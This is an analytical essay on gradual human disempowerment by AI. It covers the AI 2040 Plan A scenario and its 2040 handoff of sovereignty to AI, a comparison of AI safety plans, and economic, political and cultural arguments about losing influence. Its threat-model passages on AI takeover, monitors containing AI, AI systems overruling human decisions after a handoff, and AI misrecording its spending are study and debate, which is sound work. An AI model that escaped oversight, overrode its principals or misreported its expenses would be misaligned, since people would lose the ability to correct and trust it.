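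The group does not propose a longer delay because it expects the deal to break down eventually. Alexander points to the arms-control treaties between the United States and Russia, which lapsed after a few decades, and to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The missing 1.5% of chips could also support a secret project, which would become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade.

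The pause stops AI at about the level where, on Kulveit and colleagues' account, institutions can begin to do without people, and holds it there for several years. Rodriguez and Cox describe the paused systems as like people but cheaper and faster, with a population that doubles once or twice a year. These systems pose a much lower risk of takeover than superintelligence, since guards and monitors have a reasonable chance of containing them, but that difference would matter less to an employer deciding whether to keep its staff.

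### The parts that protect income

Only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37. Voters respond by creating a citizens' dividend, a regular payment to everyone. According to Alexander, it starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for an extreme fall in prices. It rises this fast because governments peg it to computing power, which grows enormously. The money comes from a cap-and-trade system, in which countries limit their growth and sell permits for computing power. One reader of AI Futures Project's launch post quoted a footnote from the scenario in which the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s.

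The plan's economic forecasts may be much too high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks them overly optimistic but not crazy, and adds that the plan would still work with much slower growth. If the forecasts are even roughly right, the dividend is a strong answer to the material side of absolute disempowerment, since people with that much money could afford food and shelter.

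But the dividend gives its recipients no power over the institutions that pay it. A government funded by permit sales needs neither its citizens' labour nor taxes on their wages, so on Kulveit and colleagues' account it has less reason to answer to them. Voters could defend the payment in elections as long as elections still affected what the government did. How secure people's income is under Plan A therefore depends on how well the plan protects their influence.

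People outside the two leading powers, who make up more than three-quarters of humanity, would have an income but very little influence from the beginning. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who agree to follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Alexander thinks the deal doesn't strictly need them and calls including them "a nice gesture". People in these countries would also get a smaller dividend, though a commenter on the forum post *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI* notes that the scenario includes this only because it seemed more plausible.

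### The parts that protect influence

Several elements of Plan A do more than hand out money. One is research transparency, which lets many companies in many countries reach the frontier together, so that no single group controls the only superintelligence. This is a good defence against power concentration, but it does less for ordinary citizens, because someone with no bargaining power against one AI company would not gain any if there were forty. A commenter on the launch post pointed out that Plan A does not address a US government takeover of the AI companies, although the government has the legal means and politicians would have strong motives. Such a takeover would undo much of the dispersal.

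The United States and China can also destroy each other's AI hardware if the deal collapses, an arrangement the group calls mutually assured compute destruction. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, remarks in Mowshowitz's collection of reactions that this would let any one of two to five actors trigger a shutdown for the whole world. He prefers this to a button that would let a few actors cut off their opponents and exempt themselves. As long as people hold this power, they can still halt AI, which makes it perhaps the plan's firmest means of control, but only a few heads of government hold it.

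The slower pace itself may also help. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists concentrated power, mass job loss and governments' lack of time to respond among the problems the group hopes to reduce by slowing down. Larsen told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so" rather than one year.

The two governments also limit their economic competition. Alexander gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's than at the start, and the United States could easily crush China. To prevent this, the countries confine AI-driven industry to special zones that all of them can monitor, and cap its growth. Kulveit and colleagues blame competition for most of the danger, so an agreement to limit it is a significant concession to their argument. But the cap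 is meant to keep countries level with each other, and the share of Americans with jobs still falls to 8% under it.

The scenario also includes AI forecasters, which could increase or reduce human control. They advise voters, politicians and the media on what different policies would lead to, and the group hopes that this will give sluggish governments the will to act. If this gets voters more of what they want, they have gained control in Chin and colleagues' sense. But politicians who depend on AI advice are also part of political disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues describe it. To tell these situations apart, someone would have to watch what happened when a majority rejected the advice.

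### The handoff in 2040

Once people are very certain that AI systems are aligned, which the group guesses could be around 2040, they hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer". The American president and the Chinese leader still make day-to-day decisions, but AI systems get the final say over things like nuclear missiles and refuse to cooperate if somebody attempts a coup or orders a launch for no reason. By then, Alexander argues, the remaining dangers come from people doing bad things. This is a respectable reason for handing over power, similar to that of two rival states that entrust a treaty to an AI system.

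The two layers can be hard to separate, even though setting a tax rate is clearly policy and stopping a coup is clearly sovereignty. If a large majority of Americans voted in 2055 to put people back in charge of the missiles, and the president gave the order, an AI system would have to judge whether this was an ordinary political decision or an attack on the arrangement it was guarding. Its judgement would be final, and this power to decide what counts as policy may matter more than any power over policy itself.

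Sienicki and Sienicki set the condition that people can still revise a handoff. That condition is difficult to meet when the handoff is meant to withstand bad human decisions, because revising it would be another human decision. Mowshowitz writes that after the handoff "the humans don't have leverage", and that whether they cooperate is irrelevant.

The day after the release, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that the AI Futures Project was "especially uncertain about" the structure of government and society after very advanced AI, because the question is social and political and lies further outside the group's expertise. Larsen invited others to propose better arrangements, including a regulator that industry could not capture. Larsen forecasts that industry will put tens of trillions of dollars' worth of economic pressure on governments, which would make the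 need for such arrangements serious.

Readers cannot easily tell whether the handoff is part of the plan's definition of success. The group recommends carrying out Plan A and presents the effects as predictions. The disappearance of most jobs is clearly a prediction, but the group might be recommending the handoff or only expecting it. Richard Ngo, who helped criticise drafts of the scenario, has complained more generally that its aims are hard to distinguish from details included for realism. He would also prefer a slower handoff, and Mowshowitz says the scenario's authors would too.

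They put the chance that anything like Plan A happens at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does, as Rodriguez and Cox report. Like Greenblatt's scores, the 15% figure does not indicate how much influence people would have in the futures that avoid catastrophe.

### How readers responded

Most of the public argument about Plan A concerned issues other than gradual disempowerment. Mowshowitz lists ten common objections, including doubts that America or China would ever agree, complaints that the pace is too fast or too slow, and disbelief in the economic forecasts. The writer Ramez Naam called the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism" because of its controls on computing. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, observed that people's reactions depend on whether they worry most about AI systems taking over, companies taking over or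 governments abusing their power. All three involve someone seizing or abusing power, so his classification leaves out people who worry most about gradual disempowerment.

Buterin came closer to the subject by asking why the plan's detractors did not fear humanity's "hard power" falling to zero once AI could do every task better than people. Mowshowitz went further and described gradual disempowerment without using the term, arguing that if people do not collectively steer AI development, they will turn more and more over to AI systems, "because the alternative is being outcompeted", until those systems are in charge. This would happen without the systems deceiving or attacking anyone.

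Mowshowitz does not endorse Plan A, but he cites this prospect as a reason to take plans like it seriously. This is a fair point in the plan's favour, because governments that can agree to cap their own growth have at least some means of resisting competition. In the scenario, however, they use the time they gain to prepare a handoff, which puts Plan A closer to the planned loss of control that Mowshowitz considered in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*.

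Unease about that destination was more visible by the end of 2026. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounts a conversation with someone at a large AI lab who expected a superintelligence to rule over a permanently disempowered humanity. This person did not want that outcome but thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and had already found such thinking common there. One newcomer's conversations are weak evidence of what the labs intend, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reaches a similar conclusion about the companies. Mowshowitz writes that most of them and their leaders know that handing control to AI is "deeply unwanted" but have no better solution.

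The only alternative Mowshowitz considers less doomed is not building superintelligence. This idea has some sympathy even within the AI Futures Project. Its scenario includes a Plan S, in which governments halt AI progress indefinitely, and one member said in a discussion with readers that this "might even be better than Plan A". The group recommends against Plan S mainly because it expects a halt to be unstable and hard to win support for.

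### How far the charge holds

Most of these plans define success in ways that don't rule out gradual disempowerment. People could lose their influence in a world that met the conditions set by DeepMind, Greenblatt, Bowman, or Scher and colleagues, or in one where Amodei's proposed laws worked exactly as intended. The *AI 2040* criterion is broader, since meeting it would mean avoiding both extinction and permanent rule by a few, but people could still be living on a generous dividend with little control over the systems that funded it. Aguirre comes closest to making human influence a condition of success, but would give up the technology that most of the other authors are trying to reach safely.

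The charge is much weaker as a claim about what these authors believe, because people can write a plan with a narrow scope without denying the wider risk. Greenblatt measured plans by takeover alone in 2025, and a year later helped write one that treats concentrated power as a catastrophe alongside extinction. DeepMind's researchers declined to address structural risks, but named them in the same paper.

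A plan's narrow scope is a weaker defence against criticism when its authors promise a broader result. The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a way to "reach a flourishing future", so readers can reasonably ask who would make the decisions in that future. Larsen has invited such questions. Officials may also adopt a narrow plan as if it were complete. Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready when a crisis comes, and a government in a crisis is unlikely to spend long on what the plan leaves out.

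| Plan | What must hold for it to have worked | What it leaves aside | People's influence once AI is aligned | Treatment of gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Developers prevent severe harm from misuse and misalignment | Structural risks and mistakes | Outside its scope | Explicit exclusion |
| Greenblatt (2025) | AI systems do not take over | Risks other than misalignment | Outside its scope | Explicit exclusion |
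| Bowman (2024) | The lab solves alignment, or something nearly as hard, before models become broadly superhuman | Power and the state, almost entirely | Governments are heavily involved in the major decisions | Silence |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | The halt lasts until AI can advance without risking extinction, instability or misuse | Slow loss of influence, which is not among the dangers named | No part of the stated condition for resuming | Silence |
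| Amodei (November 2026) | Outside checks and short waits keep the labs from racing into dangerous training | A general pause | The measures apply to labs and models | Silence |
| Aguirre (2025) | Nobody builds AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once | Ways of living with full AGI | People stay in charge and use AI as a tool | Partial inclusion |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) | Humanity avoids extinction and irreversible concentration of power | A settled design for government after advanced AI | People receive a dividend and run day-to-day policy; AI has the final say over sovereignty | Partial inclusion |

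## Economic influence when wages disappear

*AI 2040: Plan A* would pay people a dividend once most of them had no job. Whether a dividend can replace a wage depends on what wages do besides feed people. The economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument has four steps:

1. People steer the economy as workers and as consumers.
2. AI replaces their labour in almost every kind of work.
3. Income stops flowing to workers.
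4. Production follows other demand, so the economy serves people less and less.

Economists have modelled the loss of work and wages in some detail. Most of the dispute is about whether people would still receive the income that workers lose.

### Steering an economy by working and buying

Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US GDP at about 60% and consumer spending's at about 70%. The two figures overlap because the first measures income and the second measures spending. In their example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply a cup of coffee mostly out of self-interest, and customers can pay for it because they too do work that somebody wants. People sometimes use their economic influence deliberately, by striking, boycotting a company or avoiding jobs in an industry they think harmful. More often their influence is implicit and comes from institutions needing their work, taxes,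 service or attention. An economy that runs on people's work and sells mainly to people will produce food and housing without anyone having to press for them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share as remarkably stable for over a century, but recent figures make that claim harder to maintain. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that 2026 was on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 60%, but both indicate a decline.

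AI is probably not the main cause so far. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Unemployment had not worsened among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, compared with workers in less exposed jobs. Labour's share was also falling long before chatbots. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it fell by slightly more than four percentage points over the four decades after 1980. The argument still holds despite this decline, because it requires labour's share to be large, not constant.

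### Why wages might rise before they collapse

Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model in which the fraction of tasks that AI cannot do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages in the model grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so workers who judged the danger by their own pay could easily miss it.

Wages rise when the tasks that still need people limit how much else can get done. In the construction example from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, if AI speeds up designs and permits, more projects can start and builders' pay goes up. Wages collapse once machines can build too. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) explains that workers whose jobs a machine can fully take over will earn only what it costs to have the machine do the work, so their wages fall as that cost falls.

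It matters a great deal how complete the automation is. Growiec and colleagues write an economy's output *Y* as

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*))

where *K* is physical capital, including computers and robots, *H* is human cognitive work, and *G* combines human and AI thinking into a single input. As long as some essential tasks need a person, labour's share eventually settles near its pre-AI level, however productive AI becomes. If AI can do every essential task, labour's share tends to zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital. In the long run, an economy in which AI does 95% of the essential tasks could therefore look quite unlike one in which it does them all.

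The words "almost every" in the argument therefore matter, because wages depend on which work is left for people. Wages could still collapse if the only work left is something others can do without, such as live theatre, but they could hold up well if nothing gets built or delivered without that work.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

In a paper published through the Anthropic Institute in September 2026, Korinek and colleagues work out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the American economy by 2030. They divide the economy into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task into instances, such as reviewing one contract. A worker or a machine performs each instance, whichever is cheaper.

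In the model, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work). Workers who lose those jobs have to look for other work, for example as electricians, and the search takes time, so unemployment rises. Five quantities describe what AI does in each scenario: the share of tasks it can affect, how widely people use it on those tasks, how much cheaper it makes them, how often it replaces the worker instead of helping, and how many new tasks it creates for people. Two more describe how hard it is to change occupation.

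| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
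| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The fall from 60% to 45% in the extreme scenario is easy to reproduce. AI can affect half of the work people do, measured by what it pays. People use AI on 60% of that work, and in 90% of those cases it replaces the worker. Multiplying these gives 27%, so capital, which started with 40% of income, takes over 27% of the tasks that earned labour its 60%. Those tasks also get cheaper, and spending on them shrinks to about 67% of what it was. Finally, strong demand for machines raises the price of renting them, which multiplies capital's share by about 1.075:

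capital's share ≈ (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.27 × 0.67) × 1.075 ≈ 0.55

Labour gets the remaining 45%. Workers as a group are no poorer, because 45% of a GDP about a third larger is close to 60% of the original GDP. But the owners of capital receive nearly all the gain from AI. Among workers, total pay in cognitive occupations is 31% lower than it would have been, and workers in other occupations together gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose.

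Wages in the model depend heavily on how quickly the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9.2% lower than without AI if capital is slow to expand, and 30.1% higher if capital is available without limit at a constant price. Labour's share of income falls in both cases, to 41% in the first and 49% in the second.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median expectations imply something close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic reports that some economists who reviewed the work thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data. McCrory, one of the paper's authors, told Axios for *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that "we have agency over which future is likely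 to materialize".

The model cannot show whether people would keep that agency. It leaves out politics, catastrophic risk and any fall in demand caused by lost wages, so it does not test the claim that production would shift to other customers. It also does not specify who owns the capital or who makes decisions for the owners. It would therefore produce the same figures for two hypothetical countries where labour gets 45% of income. In one, savers elect the trustees of their pension funds, and the trustees question company managers. In the other, AI systems run both the funds and the companies, and savers see only a monthly balance.

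The scenarios therefore support the claim that income could move quickly from workers to owners, but they do not show that people would lose influence as a result. Even in the extreme case, AI performs only 30% of the economy's tasks in 2030. Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios there largely because they do not model rapid progress in robotics, and the collapse that Kulveit and colleagues describe would also need machines that can do physical work.

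### If people still own the machines

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages but denies that they will lose their income. Someone has to receive the money that AI earns. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats AI as "artificial labour", which does workers' tasks but which people can accumulate and own like machines. If AI systems receive no wages, all income comes from capital, which people own. They would not need financial skill to keep it growing, because superhuman AI could invest it for them.

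AI systems might earn wages, but Davidson expects competition to keep those wages low, since firms can quickly add AI workers by making more computers. An AI system that spends everything it earns on the computing power it runs on can't save, so it never becomes a rich customer whose wishes shape production. If AI systems did earn more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people. Davidson also sees no reason why competition would force people to let AI own anything. An owner can compete just as hard by letting AI systems make as much money as possible without supervision and keeping the profits.

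This objection defeats the third step of the argument. Losing wages matters much less if the same people, or at least some people, receive the income in another form. Davidson admits that only a small fraction of people own much capital, and expects economic power to become highly concentrated. But that would concentrate power among some people without reducing the influence of humanity as a whole.

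A commenter on Davidson's notes objected that the point about low AI wages would also imply that monkeys had nothing to fear from people, because people would multiply until they too lived at subsistence level. Davidson replied that nobody runs the human economy to supply monkeys, whereas an AI economy owned by people would supply people. The commenter also compared AI systems to companies, some of which earn more than their costs and turn the surplus into a lasting advantage. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably would not fall all the way to subsistence, though they might come close.

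### Most people own very little

A few humans still being in charge would be small comfort to most of the population. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. Among the poorer half, about half of all wealth is property, typically the family home, which does not become more productive when robots do. Many of the most promising firms are also private and therefore closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

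In a 2025 comment on Davidson's notes, someone replying on Kulveit's behalf wrote that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, and that an excellent AI adviser would not have changed that. Another commenter pointed out that such rules shut out AI systems at least as firmly as people, which seems right. The rules explain why some people would fall behind others, but not why people would fall behind AI, so unequal ownership alone cannot establish Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion.

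### Growth that the old owners miss

Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which Kulveit cited when answering Davidson, contains a reply that does concern humanity as a whole. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning aristocracy held most of the capital in almost every society and also controlled politics. Industry needed huge investments, so the aristocrats should have been perfectly placed to profit. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players at best, in many countries without violence.

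Millidge explains that growth came from factories and railways instead of farmland, and went mostly to new firms. An aristocrat who tried to invest across the whole economy would still have missed much of this growth, because outsiders struggle to buy into new firms, and successful ones often grow mainly on their own profits. If newcomers keep 1% of the value in each round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically, halving in about 69 rounds.

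But the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were also human. AI systems would threaten humanity in a similar way only if they accumulated wealth that people do not control. Growiec and colleagues suggest that managers might let an AI system administer its own proceeds to gain market share, governments might grant it legal personhood, or it might operate through human fronts. Legal scholars are already discussing companies run by AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes such companies and considers the objection that they would hasten gradual disempowerment. It answers partly that the returns from automation have to flow somewhere, and partly that people could still vote and regulate AI.

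Once AI systems hold capital, Growiec and colleagues expect the human share of the economy to shrink towards zero, even if those systems fully respect human property. Their framework leaves open whether AI will hold any capital. It can describe Davidson's world if the AI-owned fraction is set to zero, or a world more like Kulveit's if that fraction rises.

### How a small gap adds up

A simple formula shows what is at stake. If people start with a share *s*₀ of all wealth, their share after *t* years is

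share(*t*) = *s*₀ × ((1 + human growth) / (1 + total growth))^*t*

Here human growth is the yearly growth of the wealth that people direct, and total growth is that of all wealth. Suppose people direct 90% at first, their wealth grows by 27% a year and total wealth grows by 30%. These rates are only illustrative, and far higher than any country has sustained. After 30 years the human share is

0.90 × (1.27 / 1.30)^30 ≈ 0.45

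Each dollar that people started with has become about 1,300 dollars, but their share has halved. They are very rich, and no single year's change would have alarmed them. At the same rates, their share would fall to 10% after about 94 years.

The gap could arise because wealth directed by AI earns more. It could also arise if all wealth earned 30% but people spent or lost about 2.3% of theirs each year while AI systems reinvested everything. Trammell and Patel similarly argue that when almost all income comes from investments, the families that persistently save the most keep pulling further ahead of everyone else.

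Davidson disputes the assumption that there is a gap. If people own the AI systems and everything those systems earn, there is no separate pool of wealth to outgrow theirs. Even if there were, people with equally good investments could keep pace with it. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses a version of this idea in which everyone has about equally good AI advisers and so earns the same return. If both growth rates in the formula are 30%, people who start with 90% of the wealth keep that share indefinitely.

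The formula does not establish which assumption is right, but it shows that people would need to keep up almost perfectly, because a gap of three percentage points would halve their share within a generation.

Taxes could close the gap if governments managed to collect them. But Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on AI services to matter less over time, because in their model a growing share of income goes to computers and robots instead of software. Governments would have to tax that equipment or its owners, who can move their capital abroad unless countries cooperate. A commenter who debated Davidson said AI systems could also blur the line between their consumption and their business spending, much as companies do now. An AI system that bought computing power for its own purposes might record it as a business expense.

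### Owning without deciding

People might also keep their property but lose control over how it is used. Millidge observes that investors already have little power over managers, who know far more about the company and have a stronger interest in it. AI managers would be faster and harder to follow, so owners could lose practical control long before they lost ownership.

Suppose the residents of the packing-plant town own most of the plant through their pension fund. An AI system manages the fund and votes its shares, and the residents have told it to earn the best return it can. When shareholders vote on whether the plant should take more water from the river, the system votes in favour. By following the residents' instructions, it increases their pensions but leaves less water in their river.

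Davidson would reply that truthful AI advisers could warn the residents, who could then change the instructions. That is a good answer for one vote. But a fund that gives up profit to protect a river grows more slowly than one that does not, so after 30 years its share of the economy is smaller. Owners who put such wishes ahead of profit would therefore have less influence later, unless other owners did the same. People whose wealth had multiplied a thousandfold might happily accept that loss, unless it deprived them of scarce necessities such as land and water.

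Income from property also leaves people more exposed than wages do. When Kulveit argued that owners would have to rely on the state to enforce their rights, Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today. Kulveit replied that someone who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might. If nobody could earn a wage, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

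## Political and cultural influence, and how losses reinforce each other

Anyone who lives on a dividend or a pension depends on a government to pay it or to protect the property behind it. Many governments do this reasonably well today. Kulveit and colleagues think governments do so largely because they need their citizens, and may stop once they no longer need them.

### What states need from people

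The idea goes back to the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them for taxes and military service. *The Political Resource Curse* (Wiens, Poast and Clark, 2014) explains the tax side as a bargain. A ruler wants money from merchants who can move their business abroad or hide it from the tax collector. The merchants will pay more readily if they trust the ruler to treat them predictably, but they have little reason to believe a promise the ruler can freely break. A parliament that can punish the ruler makes the promise believable. A ruler who can get the money elsewhere has less reason to accept a parliament.

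Governments also need soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its secret police. Governments also need officials and judges, who use some discretion in applying the law, and they need most people to obey most laws voluntarily, since no state can afford to check every tax return.

| What the state needs | What people can withhold | What AI could supply instead | Whether oil money also removes the need |
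|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | Payment, or their work | Taxes on AI profits | Largely, in the most oil-dependent states |
| Soldiers and police | Obedience to orders | Surveillance and autonomous weapons | No, though it pays for more of them |
| Officials and judges | Cooperation, or a harsh reading of the rules | Automated administration and legal rulings | No |
| Everyday compliance | Consent, through protest or quiet evasion | Early detection and suppression of unrest | Partly, by buying support |

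Governments would probably not stop needing their citizens' taxes, office work and military service all at once. Tax revenue would shift as wages do, and the need for many office workers could disappear soon after. The need for soldiers may well disappear last, and it matters most, because soldiers who might refuse an order can still check the government after taxes and votes no longer do.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson largely accepts this argument for ordinary citizens but not for the people at the top. He can't see how the American president, the Chinese leader and the heads of AI companies would lose power if truthful AI systems were warning them. Kulveit answered that the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than they control it, so AI systems built to serve the American state would leave its officials approving decisions they had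 not made. Systems that obeyed the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight this. The disagreement affects whether to call the result gradual disempowerment or power concentration, but most people would lose their influence either way.

### Whether competition between states produced democracy

David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, makes the historical claim more strongly. He told Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries "because they've needed us". On this account, schooling and political rights made workers more productive and armies stronger, so countries that offered both outcompeted those that did not. Governments also had to let people move freely so they could get to work. Kulveit and colleagues add the examples of South Korea and Taiwan, where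 autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after two generations.

Competition is a better explanation for why states build schools than for why they hold elections. The Soviet Union taught almost everyone to read, industrialised and fielded one of the largest armies in history without letting its citizens choose their government. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite on public education, asks in the title of one work whether schooling was "education or indoctrination". Where people did win political rights, they often had to fight for them. Workers and soldiers had leverage because they were needed, but they still had to organise and use it. Duvenaud, a computer scientist, called his analysis amateur and said he hoped it would provoke historians and sociologists into doing better.

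These doubts don't rule out the weaker claim that governments find it easier to ignore people they don't need. Countries whose governments stopped needing their citizens' money partly test this claim.

### Evidence from oil states

A rentier state lives on payments from outside its own economy, usually for oil. The economist Hossein Mahdavy observed in 1970 that such a state can grow without taxing its citizens, which makes it more independent of them. Later writers reversed the American revolutionaries' slogan to "no representation without taxation". Oil money could protect a ruler both because low taxes and generous spending weaken people's demand for a say in government, and because the ruler can use the money to buy off opponents or repress them.

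Researchers have argued for decades about whether oil favours authoritarian rule. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with its own past, and found no general tendency for it to do so. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the answer depends on the period. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and foreign companies took most of the profit in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments there seized control of the industry. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it, or five times the rate if only countries producing at least $500 per person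 count as oil producers. Lall later reached the same conclusion using a better method for handling missing data.

The timing matters for AI because oil seems to have held back democracy only once the money reached the state. A government that taxed AI companies heavily to pay everyone a dividend would be in a similar position to the oil exporters after 1980, even if its intentions were good.

Wiens and colleagues studied data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. They found that as an autocracy becomes more dependent on oil and other natural resources, it becomes less likely to turn into a democracy, and that this effect builds up over time. But greater dependence had no appreciable effect on whether an existing democracy survived. Norway, Canada, Britain and the United States all had institutions for holding leaders to account before they received large oil revenues.

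Several countries fit the theory badly. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that Mexico and Indonesia were major oil producers and long-standing dictatorships when they became democracies at the end of the last century. Oil arguably financed decades of democracy in Venezuela, although the country is now authoritarian. The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil money but no allied social class when a revolution removed him in 1979. Smith and Waldner think that the curse is overwhelmingly limited to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there it may reflect which small states happened to survive. But they also describe a study which found that oil and coal revenues within the United States were associated with lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor, which suggests that some erosion is possible inside a secure democracy.

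Guyana's recent political crisis began before its oil production did, although it can look like an example of the resource curse. ExxonMobil found oil off the country's coast in 2015, and oil now provides over 37% of government revenue. After losing a confidence vote in 2018, the government delayed an election for more than a year, then lost it and held on to office for another five months. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) traces the crisis to winner-take-all politics in an ethnically divided country and to parties with little commitment to democracy. All of these problems predated the oil.

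Brooks and Kurtz's *Oil “Rents” and Political Development* describes the field as perhaps further from consensus than it was a decade or more earlier. Schmoll and Swenson's *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* agrees that there is no consensus on whether a resource curse exists, but sees substantial evidence that a lot of oil helps authoritarian governments stay in power. That would be bad for people in autocracies with large AI revenues. Established democracies have a reassuring record with oil, but this doesn't show that they could withstand advanced AI, which could make a government much less dependent on its people than oil does. Norway, despite its oil, still has to recruit soldiers, tax inspectors and judges, and it still taxes their wages.

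AI companies can also move abroad, unlike oil fields. A government that relied on their taxes would still have to bargain with someone, but according to the theory that Wiens and colleagues describe, it would make its most dependable promises to the companies' owners rather than to its citizens.

### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas and practices that compete to spread, an approach they take from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's work on cultural evolution. An idea can spread because it is useful, like a recipe, or because it exploits a weakness, like a chain letter. Until now, every idea has needed people to carry it, so ideas that badly harmed their communities tended to disappear when those communities failed. This put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become.

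The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, show that a culture dies out without people to carry it on, though the decline can be slow. They attracted converts and adopted orphans for generations, and had several thousand members at their height in the nineteenth century, but only a handful remain today. If AI systems had written the Shakers' hymns, run their farms and preached to newcomers, and other AI systems had made up most of the congregation, the faith could have kept growing after its last human member died.

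AI could also speed up cultural change. Companies already test many versions of a post or advertisement to see which holds people's attention, and AI could search far more widely for whatever persuades people or keeps them watching. Societies took decades to learn to deal with spam and online radicalisation, and they might have much less time to learn to resist new problems like these.

Davidson calls the point about human carriers a great one, but thinks human consumers would set a new limit. AI may produce most films, news and companionship, but if people still have most of the money, producers will have to offer what people want. Few people want to die, so few would pay for an ideology that called for human extinction. And if some people become addicted to harmful content, others will see them doing badly and copy those who are doing well.

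Kulveit responded that this takes consumers' wants as given, when culture largely creates them. As an example, he said that anonymous Twitter (now X) accounts run by people in India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produced culture, and that Musk remains exceptionally productive whatever he reads. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf said that ownership does little to resolve the problem, since people already own the sites that publish clickbait, and shareholders who may dislike the articles still keep the profits.

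Another commenter offered a better defence of Davidson's position. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire even though he attacked people like them, because the few writers who flattered aristocrats were much less witty. With advanced AI, wit would no longer be scarce. If groups that wanted people to stay in charge paid for only 1% of all content, that 1% could be nearly as entertaining as the rest, and audiences could choose it if they found its message more appealing. This defence depends on people still finding that message appealing, and Kulveit expects culture to change what people find appealing.

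Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, regards culture as the most dangerous of the three areas because losses there are hidden from the people who suffer them. People know when they have lost a job or a vote, but those whose values have drifted may just feel that they now want different things, and so have no reason to boycott a company or vote against a government. For Sahoo, memetic capture happens when AI displaces people from producing, selecting, passing on and arguing about culture, and people can no longer recognise that this has happened.

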